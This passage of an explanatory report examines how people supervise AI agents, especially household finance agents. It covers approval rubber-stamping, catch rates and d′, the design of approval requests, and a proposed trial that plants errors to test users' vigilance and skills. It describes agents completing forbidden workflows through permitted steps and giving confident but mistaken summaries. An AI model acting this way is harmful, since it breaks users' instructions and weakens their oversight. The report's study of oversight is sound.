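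Approving an extra action isn't always a mistake. Most people evidently thought the call to the airport was helpful, and some may have wanted the insurance. Before the day began, Yan had asked participants how an assistant should handle similar actions, and their answers are a better guide to whether they were using their judgment. The rule-setters later received 56 requests for things they had said an assistant should never do, and they approved 24. They may have changed their minds when they saw the details, or agreed because it was easy.

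People in all three groups reported feeling in control, and their ratings did not reliably differ. A household could therefore feel equally in control under a design that protects it less.

The exercise took about 11 minutes and involved no real money. The people who approved everything spent an average of about eight seconds on each action, and might have taken longer over their own bank accounts. They might also have become less careful after a month of requests. Yan recruited some of the rule-setters later than everyone else, but the result was similar without them. The four categories were very broad. Someone who is happy for an agent to pay for a taxi but not a lounge pass can't express that in a single rule about spending, so "ask" is a reasonable answer. The spending caps and merchant restrictions that OpenAI and Visa are working on could settle more cases in advance.

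### What the request tells people

A request can look harmless because the problem lies in something the agent did earlier. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent later asks to send the auditor a report. The recipient is correct, but the agent built the report from the full invoices. A household agent could make the same kind of mistake by moving £1,000 into a locked account three times after Owen told it to keep £3,000 within reach. Each transfer might look fine, but together they could break his instruction.

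*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested what people need to see to catch such problems. Eighty volunteers, in four groups of 20, each decided on 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. The first group saw only a short description of each action. The second also saw the exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third saw all that plus the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth saw the same facts as the third, but the request linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect in plain words.

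| Information in the request | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Original instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, organised around the effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Better approval requests cut bad approvals by more than half, but people took about twice as long over each decision and found the work more demanding. Nearly three-quarters of the improvement came from adding information. Organising the same facts reduced bad approvals by a further 8 percentage points, but with 20 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly range from a 20-point reduction to a 4-point increase. Organising the facts made no difference when the problem depended on a chain of earlier steps; people approved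 7 of 30 such bad requests with either design.

The volunteers knew that their job was to review requests, and half of the requests were bad. This setup is good for comparing designs, but people using a reliable agent will see bad requests far less often and will usually be thinking about something else.

### Telling judgment from rubber-stamping

Claude Code's 97% approval rate could reflect excellent reviewing if nearly all the commands were safe, but someone who rejected three in a hundred at random would have the same rate. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, similarly argues that a record of what people accepted and rejected can't show whether they reviewed the systems' work carefully or rubber-stamped it. The test with the dangerous command is the reason to think rubber-stamping is likely.

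The catch rate isn't enough by itself either, since a person who rejects everything has a perfect one. A measure called sensitivity, written *d′* and pronounced "d-prime", takes both kinds of error into account:

*d′* = *z*(share of bad proposals rejected) − *z*(share of good proposals rejected)

The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The better a person tells good proposals from bad ones, the higher their *d′*. It is zero for someone who rejects both equally often, whether they reject 1% of each or 90%.

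Hossain and colleagues' volunteers rejected 54 of 120 bad requests (45.0%) and 10 of 120 good ones (8.3%) when they saw the short description. With the fullest and best-organised requests, they rejected 91 bad ones (75.8%) and 17 good ones (14.2%).

- Short description: *d′* = −0.126 − (−1.383) ≈ 1.26
- Fullest request: *d′* = 0.701 − (−1.073) ≈ 1.77

The two designs in between score about 1.45 and 1.60. People got better at telling good requests from bad, but they also became more suspicious of all requests. If people with the short description had been suspicious enough to reject 14.2% of good requests, their *d′* of 1.26 implies they would have caught about 57% of the bad ones. So extra suspicion alone could account for around 12 of the 31 points of improvement in the catch rate.

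On the same measure, *d′*, the people in Yan's study who had to approve or refuse each action score about 1.8, because they refused 59.6% of the extra actions and only 5.9% of the necessary ones. They took only a few seconds per action, probably because they just had to notice extras that nobody had asked for, such as a lounge pass. Anthropic doesn't report how often its testers rejected harmless commands. If they rejected 3% of them, the rate at which real users reject requests in general, their *d′* would be about 0.8, which is better than chance but poor for a command that was meant to be obviously dangerous.

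### A year of approvals

Suppose Ruth and Owen's agent asks them to approve 40 actions a month, or 480 a year. If 1% are wrong, that makes 4.8 errors a year. How many the couple would catch depends heavily on which study's participants they resemble.

| Catch rate | People it comes from | Errors caught in a year | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Coding testers after 50 or more requests | 0.2 | 4.6 |
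| 13.6% | All coding testers | 0.7 | 4.1 |
| 59.6% | People who approved every action in the simulated day | 2.9 | 1.9 |

These rates come from very different settings, so the table isn't a forecast. Ruth might spot a payment to a stranger more easily than a tester spots a bad command. But nearly two-fifths of the actions in Yan's simulated day were extra ones, which gave people plenty of reason to stay alert. Ruth and Owen would have less reason, because they would meet an error only about once every ten weeks.

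People often miss things that they rarely encounter. In an experiment described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when a target appeared half the time, but 30% when it appeared 1% of the time. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, note that well under 1% of cancer screenings and airport baggage checks contain a real target. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and baggage screeners also miss more targets when they are rare, and that researchers have found the effect hard to reduce. Judging a financial proposal is different from searching for an object, but the 59.6% is probably too optimistic for a household with an agent that rarely makes mistakes. Planting errors in the agent's proposals would measure the household's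 actual catch rate.

If the couple performed like the volunteers with the fullest requests, they would catch more of the errors, 3.6 out of 4.8. But they would also refuse 67 of the 475 good actions and spend nearly four and a half hours a year on approvals, compared with just over two for the short descriptions. Almost all their refusals would be mistakes, and after a few months of those they might well start approving everything.

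### When an agent should ask

If agents asked about fewer actions, people would have more time for each one. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, worked out when an agent should stop for a check during a task with several steps. They first watched eight people use agents. The participants nearly always checked whether the result looked right, then went back through the steps to find what had gone wrong, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest.

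The model adds up the expected time for this routine and places the checks to minimize the total. Suppose a task has ten steps and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time. It has a 35% chance of finishing without an error (0.9 to the power of 10). If the agent goes wrong at step two and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo nine steps. With a check after step five, it has to redo four. But every check takes time, so stopping after each step would waste more time than it saved.

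Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Checks timed by the model cut the average time per task by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred them. They cut the time by about 29% when the error came early, but made the task slightly longer when it came late.

The model has two weaknesses as a guide for agents that handle money. It assumes that a user who checks a step can tell whether it is right, which isn't true when users rubber-stamp steps. Even in the preliminary study, people missed an error in 5 of 40 trials. The model also accounts only for time, although an agent can't always redo a payment. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding compulsory checks for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is.

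Whether it is worth asking Ruth to approve an action depends on how much a mistake would cost. As a rough example, if 1% of proposals are wrong and she catches 60% of those, asking her about a £12 purchase saves 7p on average (1% × 60% × £12). At £15 an hour, half a minute of her time is worth more than that. If a mistaken transfer would cost £500 to put right, asking her about the transfer saves £3 on average, but only 25p if she approves by reflex and catches just 5% of errors. A cap on small purchases and a monthly list of them would therefore make more sense than asking about each one, and would leave her more attention for the transfer.

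People don't want agents to stop asking altogether, though. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) had 15 people judge how far a shopping agent should go without confirmation. Even when the item suited the buyer, was returnable, had a normal price and came with good information, 37 of 63 judgments were against an automatic purchase. The judges played an imaginary buyer, and two of them co-wrote the paper. But the paper also cites a survey of more than 25,000 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks and only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase by itself.

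The 15 judges disagreed about where to draw the line, so no single rule would suit everyone. Each judge's preferences could be predicted fairly well from 30 to 40 of their earlier judgments, which suggests that an agent could learn what to ask each person about. Yan similarly proposes that after repeated approvals, the agent could suggest a narrower rule, such as always allowing payments to a particular recipient. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. If Owen approved forty transfers without reading them, an agent that learned from those approvals would learn to stop asking him. It would be safer for the agent to learn from a few choices he had made carefully, and to have him confirm any rule before it took effect.

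### Questions people can answer

Ruth and Owen could approve a plan instead of 40 separate actions. Once a month, the agent could propose to pay the usual bills, keep £3,000 available for the roof and move anything above that into the best account without a lock-in. They can judge this without knowing much about banking, because it concerns what they want to do with their money. Zhou and colleagues also recommend reviewing plans before an agent starts, since many early errors come from misunderstood goals.

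Agreeing to a plan helps only if the agent sticks to it. One programmer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed had approved an action expecting one thing, and the agent did another. A household's agent should ask before doing anything outside the plan, such as opening an account with a lock-in. The reason for a refusal also needs to be clear. Ruth may reject a savings account because she dislikes that bank or because she doesn't want to move the money at all, and an agent that can't tell which will keep asking.

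The request should state the consequence in plain words and repeat the relevant instruction. Owen can check a message like "You asked to keep £3,000 for the roof; this transfer would leave £2,000", but not one that shows only the name of a fund and an *Approve* button. Hossain and colleagues' results support including this information, but provide less evidence on how best to arrange it. The researchers also warn that a confident but mistaken summary could mislead people, and they based their own summaries on a record of what the agent had done rather than on the agent's account. For an agent that handles money, the bank could supply the figures.

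A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of how people check an agent's work. A new design helped participants find errors faster and feel surer of their decisions, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing agents ran tests and inspected the results, but didn't obtain the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident across tasks, even though they found defects much more often in some than in others. Owen could likewise study a chart of a fund's past returns for ten minutes without learning that the fund charges an exit fee.

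Reviewing a monthly plan in one sitting would also spare Ruth and Owen the competing tasks that made people miss faults in the complacency experiment. None of these studies tested what people learned from approving an agent's actions, so it is unclear whether the review would teach them anything.

### Time to undo

Some actions don't need approval in advance if people can reverse them afterwards. Zhong and colleagues built a system that holds an agent's changes to files until the user has reviewed them all at once. It interrupts the user only for sensitive access that nobody could undo, such as reading a password. Yan suggests a short countdown before an action, during which the user can cancel it.

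Banks and agents could do something similar with money. An agent might schedule a transfer for the following evening, tell Ruth, and go ahead unless she objects. This would give her time to remember the roof without making her respond to every sensible transfer. The agent should still wait for her approval before paying someone new or depositing money into a locked account, because that money may be difficult to get back.

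A delay helps only if people can notice the error before the delay ends. Among the reports of damaged files in which Zhong and colleagues could tell when users found out, 83% of users noticed immediately. Ruth would probably notice within a day that an agent was about to pay the wrong person. But an unsuitable pension fund could look fine for years, so Owen's protection depends on whether he understood the plan when he agreed to it.

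## Testing what users still understand after years of delegation

To find out whether Owen understands his plan, someone has to question him about it when he can't use the agent. Nobody has done this with people who have used an AI money agent for years. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) lists, among other open questions, how handing work to AI affects people over years or decades and whether those effects depend on how skilled they were at the start. A three-year trial could address both questions for household finance if it measured the right things.

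### Why existing measures fall short

Researchers usually measure financial knowledge with a short quiz. The best known has three questions, which the economists Annamaria Lusardi and Olivia Mitchell devised:

1. *Interest.* You put $100 in an account that pays 2% a year. After five years, do you have more than $102, exactly $102 or less?
2. *Inflation.* Your account pays 1% and prices rise by 2%. After a year, can you buy more with the money, the same or less?
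3. *Diversification.* True or false: one company's shares are usually safer than a fund that holds many companies' shares.

The correct answers to the three questions are more, less and false. The questions are still widely used, including in a survey of Chinese households that Shi (2026) covers in *Financial literacy shows uptick among households*. But they test general knowledge, not whether people monitor their own finances. Three questions are also too few to detect small changes, and someone who answers them all correctly at the start can't improve their score.

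The OECD's *Toolkit for Measuring Financial Literacy, Inclusion and Well-Being* (2026) has a longer questionnaire that covers knowledge, behaviour, attitudes and the use of digital services. In the OECD's 2023 survey, adults averaged 60 out of 100 and 34% reached the target score of 70, so most people's scores could still rise or fall. However, questions about behaviour become ambiguous once an agent does the work. If Ruth reports that her bills get paid on time, that may be true only because the agent pays them.

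Satisfaction surveys measure how users feel, and Yan's participants felt about as much in control under the design that protected them least as under the others. Investment returns mainly measure the agent's performance rather than the user's understanding.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Personal Finance*, the OECD (2026) proposes a set of competencies for people who use AI to make financial decisions. The risks it identifies, including invented facts, commercial influence and loss of privacy, suggest that tests should cover more than general knowledge. Users should be able to check an agent's claims against a bank's own terms and notice when the agent recommends a product from a company that pays the agent's developer. They should also know which accounts the agent can access and how to revoke that access.

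### Three groups of households

The trial would need a bank that is about to introduce its own agent, because the bank could decide who gets the agent first and, with customers' consent, supply their account records. Researchers would randomly assign households to three groups. The bank would offer the first group an agent that needs confirmation before it acts, and the second group full delegation. The third group would keep the ordinary banking app until the trial ended.

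The researchers would assign whole households because Ruth and Owen share their bills. If only Ruth had the agent, Owen would stop seeing the bills too. But the researchers would test each partner separately, since one may know far more than the other.

Researchers should recruit both experienced money managers such as Ruth and newcomers such as her daughter. Otherwise, a finding of no skill decay might only mean that most participants had little skill to begin with.

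Three years is a compromise. Pilots' mental skills faded within four months without practice, but a household may compare broadband deals only once a year and rebalance a pension even less often. In a shorter trial, the group without an agent would get so little practice that the others could hardly fall behind. Ruth's daughter might miss out on learning for much longer than three years, so the researchers should ask the youngest participants for permission to retest them later.

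### What to measure

| Measure | What it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge quiz | General knowledge | Does inflation reduce what savings can buy? |
| Unaided tasks | Skill and judgment | Choose between two loans |
| Questions about one's own accounts | Attention | What does your pension charge each year? |
| Planted errors | Supervision of the agent | A proposal that breaks the user's instructions |
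| Confidence ratings | Calibration | How sure are you of that answer? |

Quiz scores can be compared with other surveys, but the unaided tasks most resemble what people would have to do if they lost the agent. Suppose a borrower needs £6,000, can afford either of two loans and wants to pay as little as possible overall. One loan costs £185 a month for three years plus a £150 fee. The other costs £122 a month for five years with no fee. The first costs £6,810 in total and the second £7,320, so anyone who compares only the monthly payments or only the fees will choose the more expensive loan.

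Another task could describe someone who needs a new roof in the spring and is offered a savings account with a lock-in. Participants could use a calculator and the bank's documents, as they could at home, but not AI or a search engine. Cash and colleagues expect people to lose the particular skills they hand over more than basic abilities such as working memory, which is a reason to use financial tasks instead of general tests of memory or reasoning.

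The researchers should name the unaided tasks as their main measure before the trial starts. If five unrelated measures each have a 5% chance of showing a difference by accident, the chance that at least one does is about 23%.

The researchers would check participants' answers about their own accounts against the bank's records. If Owen has £50,000 in his pension and thinks it charges 0.3% a year when it charges 0.8%, he is underestimating the cost by £250 a year. The researchers would then time how long he takes to find the right figure. If he finds it in two minutes, he hasn't been paying attention but can easily catch up, whereas being unable to find it at all is a more serious problem.

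### Time to relearn

Someone who fails the loan task after three years of delegation may have lost the skill or may only need a reminder. Measuring how long they take to relearn it helps tell these apart. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus used this method in the 1880s, when he measured how much faster he could learn lists of syllables the second time.

At the end of the trial, everyone who failed the task would get a short lesson, then work through new examples until they ranked four loans by cost correctly twice in a row, which is hard to do by guessing. Suppose Ruth passed at the start and failed three years later. If she relearned the method in eight minutes, she would have lost little that matters. If she needed 50 minutes, about as long as a beginner, she would have lost most of the skill.

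Her daughter might also need 50 minutes, but she would have lost nothing, because she couldn't do the task at the start. The researchers would compare newcomers who had an agent with those who did not to find out whether the agent had kept her from learning. The lesson has to come at the end because teaching people earlier would raise their later scores.

The trial should also measure confidence, because people who don't realise they need to relearn a skill are unlikely to do so, even if it would take only eight minutes.

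### When confidence outlasts knowledge

Research on ageing suggests that people can lose financial knowledge without noticing. In *Old Age and the Decline in Financial Literacy*, Finke, Howe and Huston found that scores on a financial quiz fell steadily after age 60, while confidence in making financial decisions did not. The survey they used asked more than 3,850 Americans 16 questions about basic finance, borrowing, investing and insurance, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Cognitive declines + increased confidence = financial mistakes* (2016). Newswise reports that average scores halved between ages 65 and 85.

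UW-Extension's *Old Age and the Decline in Financial Literacy* (2017) points out that the study compared people of different ages instead of following the same people over time, so the 85-year-olds may never have known as much as the 65-year-olds. Finke and colleagues argue against this explanation because scores declined at nearly the same rate among men, people who owned shares and people with degrees. Those similar rates make the explanation less likely, but only repeated tests of the same people can measure how much each person lost.

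A later American project did follow the same people, testing more than 1,000 older adults for up to 12 years, according to PLANADVISER. Their average age was 81 at the start. The Pension Research Council's *Financial and Health Literacy Falls As Adults Age* reports that scores fell for about 87% of them, and that the average dropped from about 70% by roughly one percentage point a year. The test covered health as well as finance. At that rate, the oldest participants in a three-year trial would lose about three points even if they never used an agent, and researchers who tested only agent users would probably attribute that loss to the agent.

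Looking up answers can also make people overconfident. *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own* (Ward, 2021) found, in eight experiments with 1,917 people, that those who searched Google had trouble telling what they knew from what they had looked up. Texas McCombs' *We're Not as Smart as Google Makes Us Think We Are* describes one experiment in which people answered ten general knowledge questions, with or without Google, then predicted their score on another test without it. Those who had used Google predicted significantly higher scores. The effect disappeared when Ward delayed the search results by 25 seconds, perhaps because the wait gave people time to notice that they didn't know the answer.

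In the last experiment, people answered 50 questions using Google or Wikipedia and later had to say where each answer had come from. Google users more often thought they had known the answers themselves. People who use an agent could likewise think they had made decisions that the agent made. The trial could test this by asking Ruth whether she or the agent found her current broadband deal, then checking her answer against the agent's log.

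Some recent studies of AI, but not all, have also found problems with self-assessment. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes a study led by Aalto University in Finland, in which about 500 people worked on logic problems from an American law school entrance test. Those who used ChatGPT did better than those who didn't, but they overestimated their scores. People who knew more about AI were more overconfident. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) puts the improvement at about three points and the overestimate at about four. The participants judged work they had done with ChatGPT, so the study doesn't show how well they would judge their unaided ability.

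*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned participants to do tasks with or without AI. Using AI made people worse at judging how much time it saves, and they chose to use it more often afterwards. By contrast, in the fractions experiment by Maier and colleagues, every group underestimated its test scores on average, including those who had practised with AI, perhaps because knowing a test was coming made participants cautious.

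Whether people ask an AI for advice or are just shown it may matter as well. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), confidence matched the quality of answers less closely among people who asked an AI for advice. In a second study, showing people the advice had no such effect. Each person answered questions about only four events, so these are rough measures of calibration.

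### Scoring confidence

The trial would need more questions than that. Participants could answer 20 and rate their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. Suppose three people each get 14 right.

| Stated confidence | Average confidence minus share correct | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% on every answer | 0 points | 0.21 |
| 95% on every answer | 25 points | 0.27 |
| 95% on right answers, 30% on wrong ones | 5.5 points | 0.03 |

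The squared error, known as the Brier score, compares each confidence rating with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. The first person looks perfectly calibrated on average but can't tell which six answers are wrong. The third is slightly overconfident overall but knows which answers to check, which is more useful for supervising an agent. The trial should report both numbers. It should also ask people to predict their total before they start, as Ward did, because people decide whether to seek help before they see how well they do.

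Asking people to explain their answers at length would reveal more, but it might also change how well they judge their own understanding. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) tested three ways of making people think while they learned from a chatbot, with 85 participants. Having them explain the material to their future selves brought perceived and actual understanding closest together, though it took more mental effort. That might be a good feature for an agent, but researchers who asked for such explanations every year could end up reducing the overconfidence they were trying to measure. They should save these explanations for the final session.

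### Planted errors and airport security

Airports already test people who rarely see a real problem. Many use threat image projection, which inserts pre-recorded images of weapons or bombs into the X-ray images of passengers' bags. The software typically does this to 1–4% of bags. It records whether the screener presses a button to report the threat, then identifies the image as fake.

Researchers can use the records to see when people's attention slips. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre, describes a study in which airport screeners with a high workload began to detect a smaller share of threats after ten minutes. The initial drop was only 2%, but it steepened as the shift went on. According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, the EU lets screeners inspect images for only 20 minutes at a time. Researchers testing Ruth should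 therefore record how many other proposals she has just reviewed.

In *How realistic is threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening?*, screeners judged that 24% of a sample of fake threat images had visible flaws and 26% showed unrealistic situations. *Evaluating artifact effects in threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening* (2025) warns that artificial-looking images may undermine the method. If every planted financial error involved a bank nobody had heard of, users would learn to spot the tests without getting better at spotting mistakes. The researchers should copy errors that real agents have made, such as moving money the user had asked to keep available. They should include some that are hard to notice, such as choosing a fund with a high exit fee.

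Suppose the trial gave each confirm-before-act user four planted errors a year. The number needed to estimate a catch rate of 14%, close to what Anthropic's testers achieved, to within 5 percentage points is

1.96² × 0.14 × 0.86 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 185.

The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. At four errors a year, one household would take 46 years to see 185 errors, so the trial could estimate catch rates for groups but not for Ruth alone. The formula assumes that responses are independent. If some people check everything and others check nothing, showing four errors to one person provides less information than showing one error to each of four people. With a correlation of 0.3 between the same person's responses, the trial would need about 350 errors, or 88 people with four each.

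People who delegate fully receive no approval requests, so the researchers would plant errors in their monthly summaries instead. People without an agent receive neither requests nor summaries, so the yearly test should include a set of imaginary proposals, some good and some bad, to compare all three groups. To calculate *d′*, which measures how well people tell good proposals from bad ones, the researchers would also count how many good proposals people refused.

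### Planting errors without doing harm

Airport screeners are paid to find threats, but households would risk their own money and peace of mind. Participants should agree in advance to receive a few fake proposals, without knowing when. The bank must block every fake, even if the user approves it, and explain it within a day. Otherwise, Ruth might think she had moved money and make plans that depended on it. The researchers should avoid fakes that would frighten people, such as a report that someone had emptied their account, and should exclude anyone struggling with debt from the study.

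These precautions would probably make the catch rate higher in the trial than in ordinary use. People who know that planted errors are coming may check more carefully, and explaining each one teaches them what to look for. The researchers could limit the effect of the explanations by comparing how often people catch their first planted error with how often others catch theirs when they receive none until the third year.

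### Estimating the effect

For each kind of agent, the main estimate would be the average change among people offered the agent minus the average change among people not yet offered it. Suppose scores on the unaided tasks go from 62 to 61 in the group offered confirm-before-act, and from 62 to 66 in the group without an offer:

(61 − 62) − (66 − 62) = −5 points.

Without a comparison group, the agent's users would seem to have lost only one point. But non-users gained four points over the same period, so the estimated effect would be a loss of five points. If both groups had lost three points because of age, the estimate would be zero.

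The analysis should keep everyone who was offered the agent in the offered group, including those who never use it. Leaving out the non-users would repeat the problem in the robo-adviser studies, where people who joined already differed from people who didn't.

The researchers also have to decide how small an effect they want to be able to detect. On a test with a standard deviation of 20 points, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is 4 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

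2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 392 people.

Adjusting for baseline scores can reduce this number because they explain some of the differences between people's final scores. If baseline and final scores have a correlation of 0.6, the adjustment multiplies the requirement by 1 − 0.6², or 0.64, which gives 251. Subtracting each person's baseline score from their final score would require 314. Both methods estimate the same effect because assignment is random, so the researchers should choose the adjustment.

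| Situation | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Final scores only | 392 |
| Adjusted for baseline scores | 251 |
| Also, the offer raises use of an agent by only 60 percentage points | 698 |
| Also, 30% of people drop out | 997 |

The figure in the third row is so much larger because an effect of 0.2 on people who use the agent becomes an average of only 0.12 across everyone who is offered it. A trial with three groups of about 1,000 people would be large for a university but manageable for a bank with millions of customers. The trial would need about twice as many people to detect the same effect separately in experienced money managers and newcomers.

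### Practice, dropout and outside help

People tend to do better on a test they have taken before. Comparing groups removes this practice effect if it is equal in all of them, and using different questions each year would reduce it. A harder problem is that a question about pension fees might prompt a participant to look up their own. Because this could happen more often in one group than another, the researchers should test some randomly chosen people only at the end.

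Dropout could bias the results more, because people who feel they no longer understand their finances may be the least willing to take a test on them. If 30% of the agent group dropped out, and those people would have scored 10 points lower than the rest, the group's average would look 3 points too high. That error is three-quarters of the 4-point effect the trial is meant to detect. Paying people more for the final session would help, as would continuing to test those who stop using the agent. The researchers should also report how much the result would change under different assumptions about the missing scores.

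Participants might get help from another AI, both during the tests and in the years between them. The National Repository of Academic Texts' *ОЕСР* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the OECD's paper on AI, reports that more than a third of people in OECD countries used AI for financial decisions or to learn about personal finance in 2025. Some people in the group without the bank's agent would surely use an outside one. If that cut the difference in use between the groups from 60 percentage points to 30, the trial would need four times as many people. The researchers can't fairly forbid outside agents for three years, but they can ask participants about them each year and, with consent, check whether any connect to participants' accounts.

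The researchers can be stricter during the tests themselves. An agent could answer nearly every question about Owen's accounts, and people with an agent would probably find it easiest to cheat, which would hide the loss the trial is looking for. Supervised sessions, with phones put away, would prevent most of this but might discourage some people from taking part. If supervising everyone costs too much, the researchers could supervise a random fifth of each group and let the others take the tests at home. If the home scores turned out much higher, the researchers would have to rely on the supervised scores, which would leave them with far fewer people than planned.
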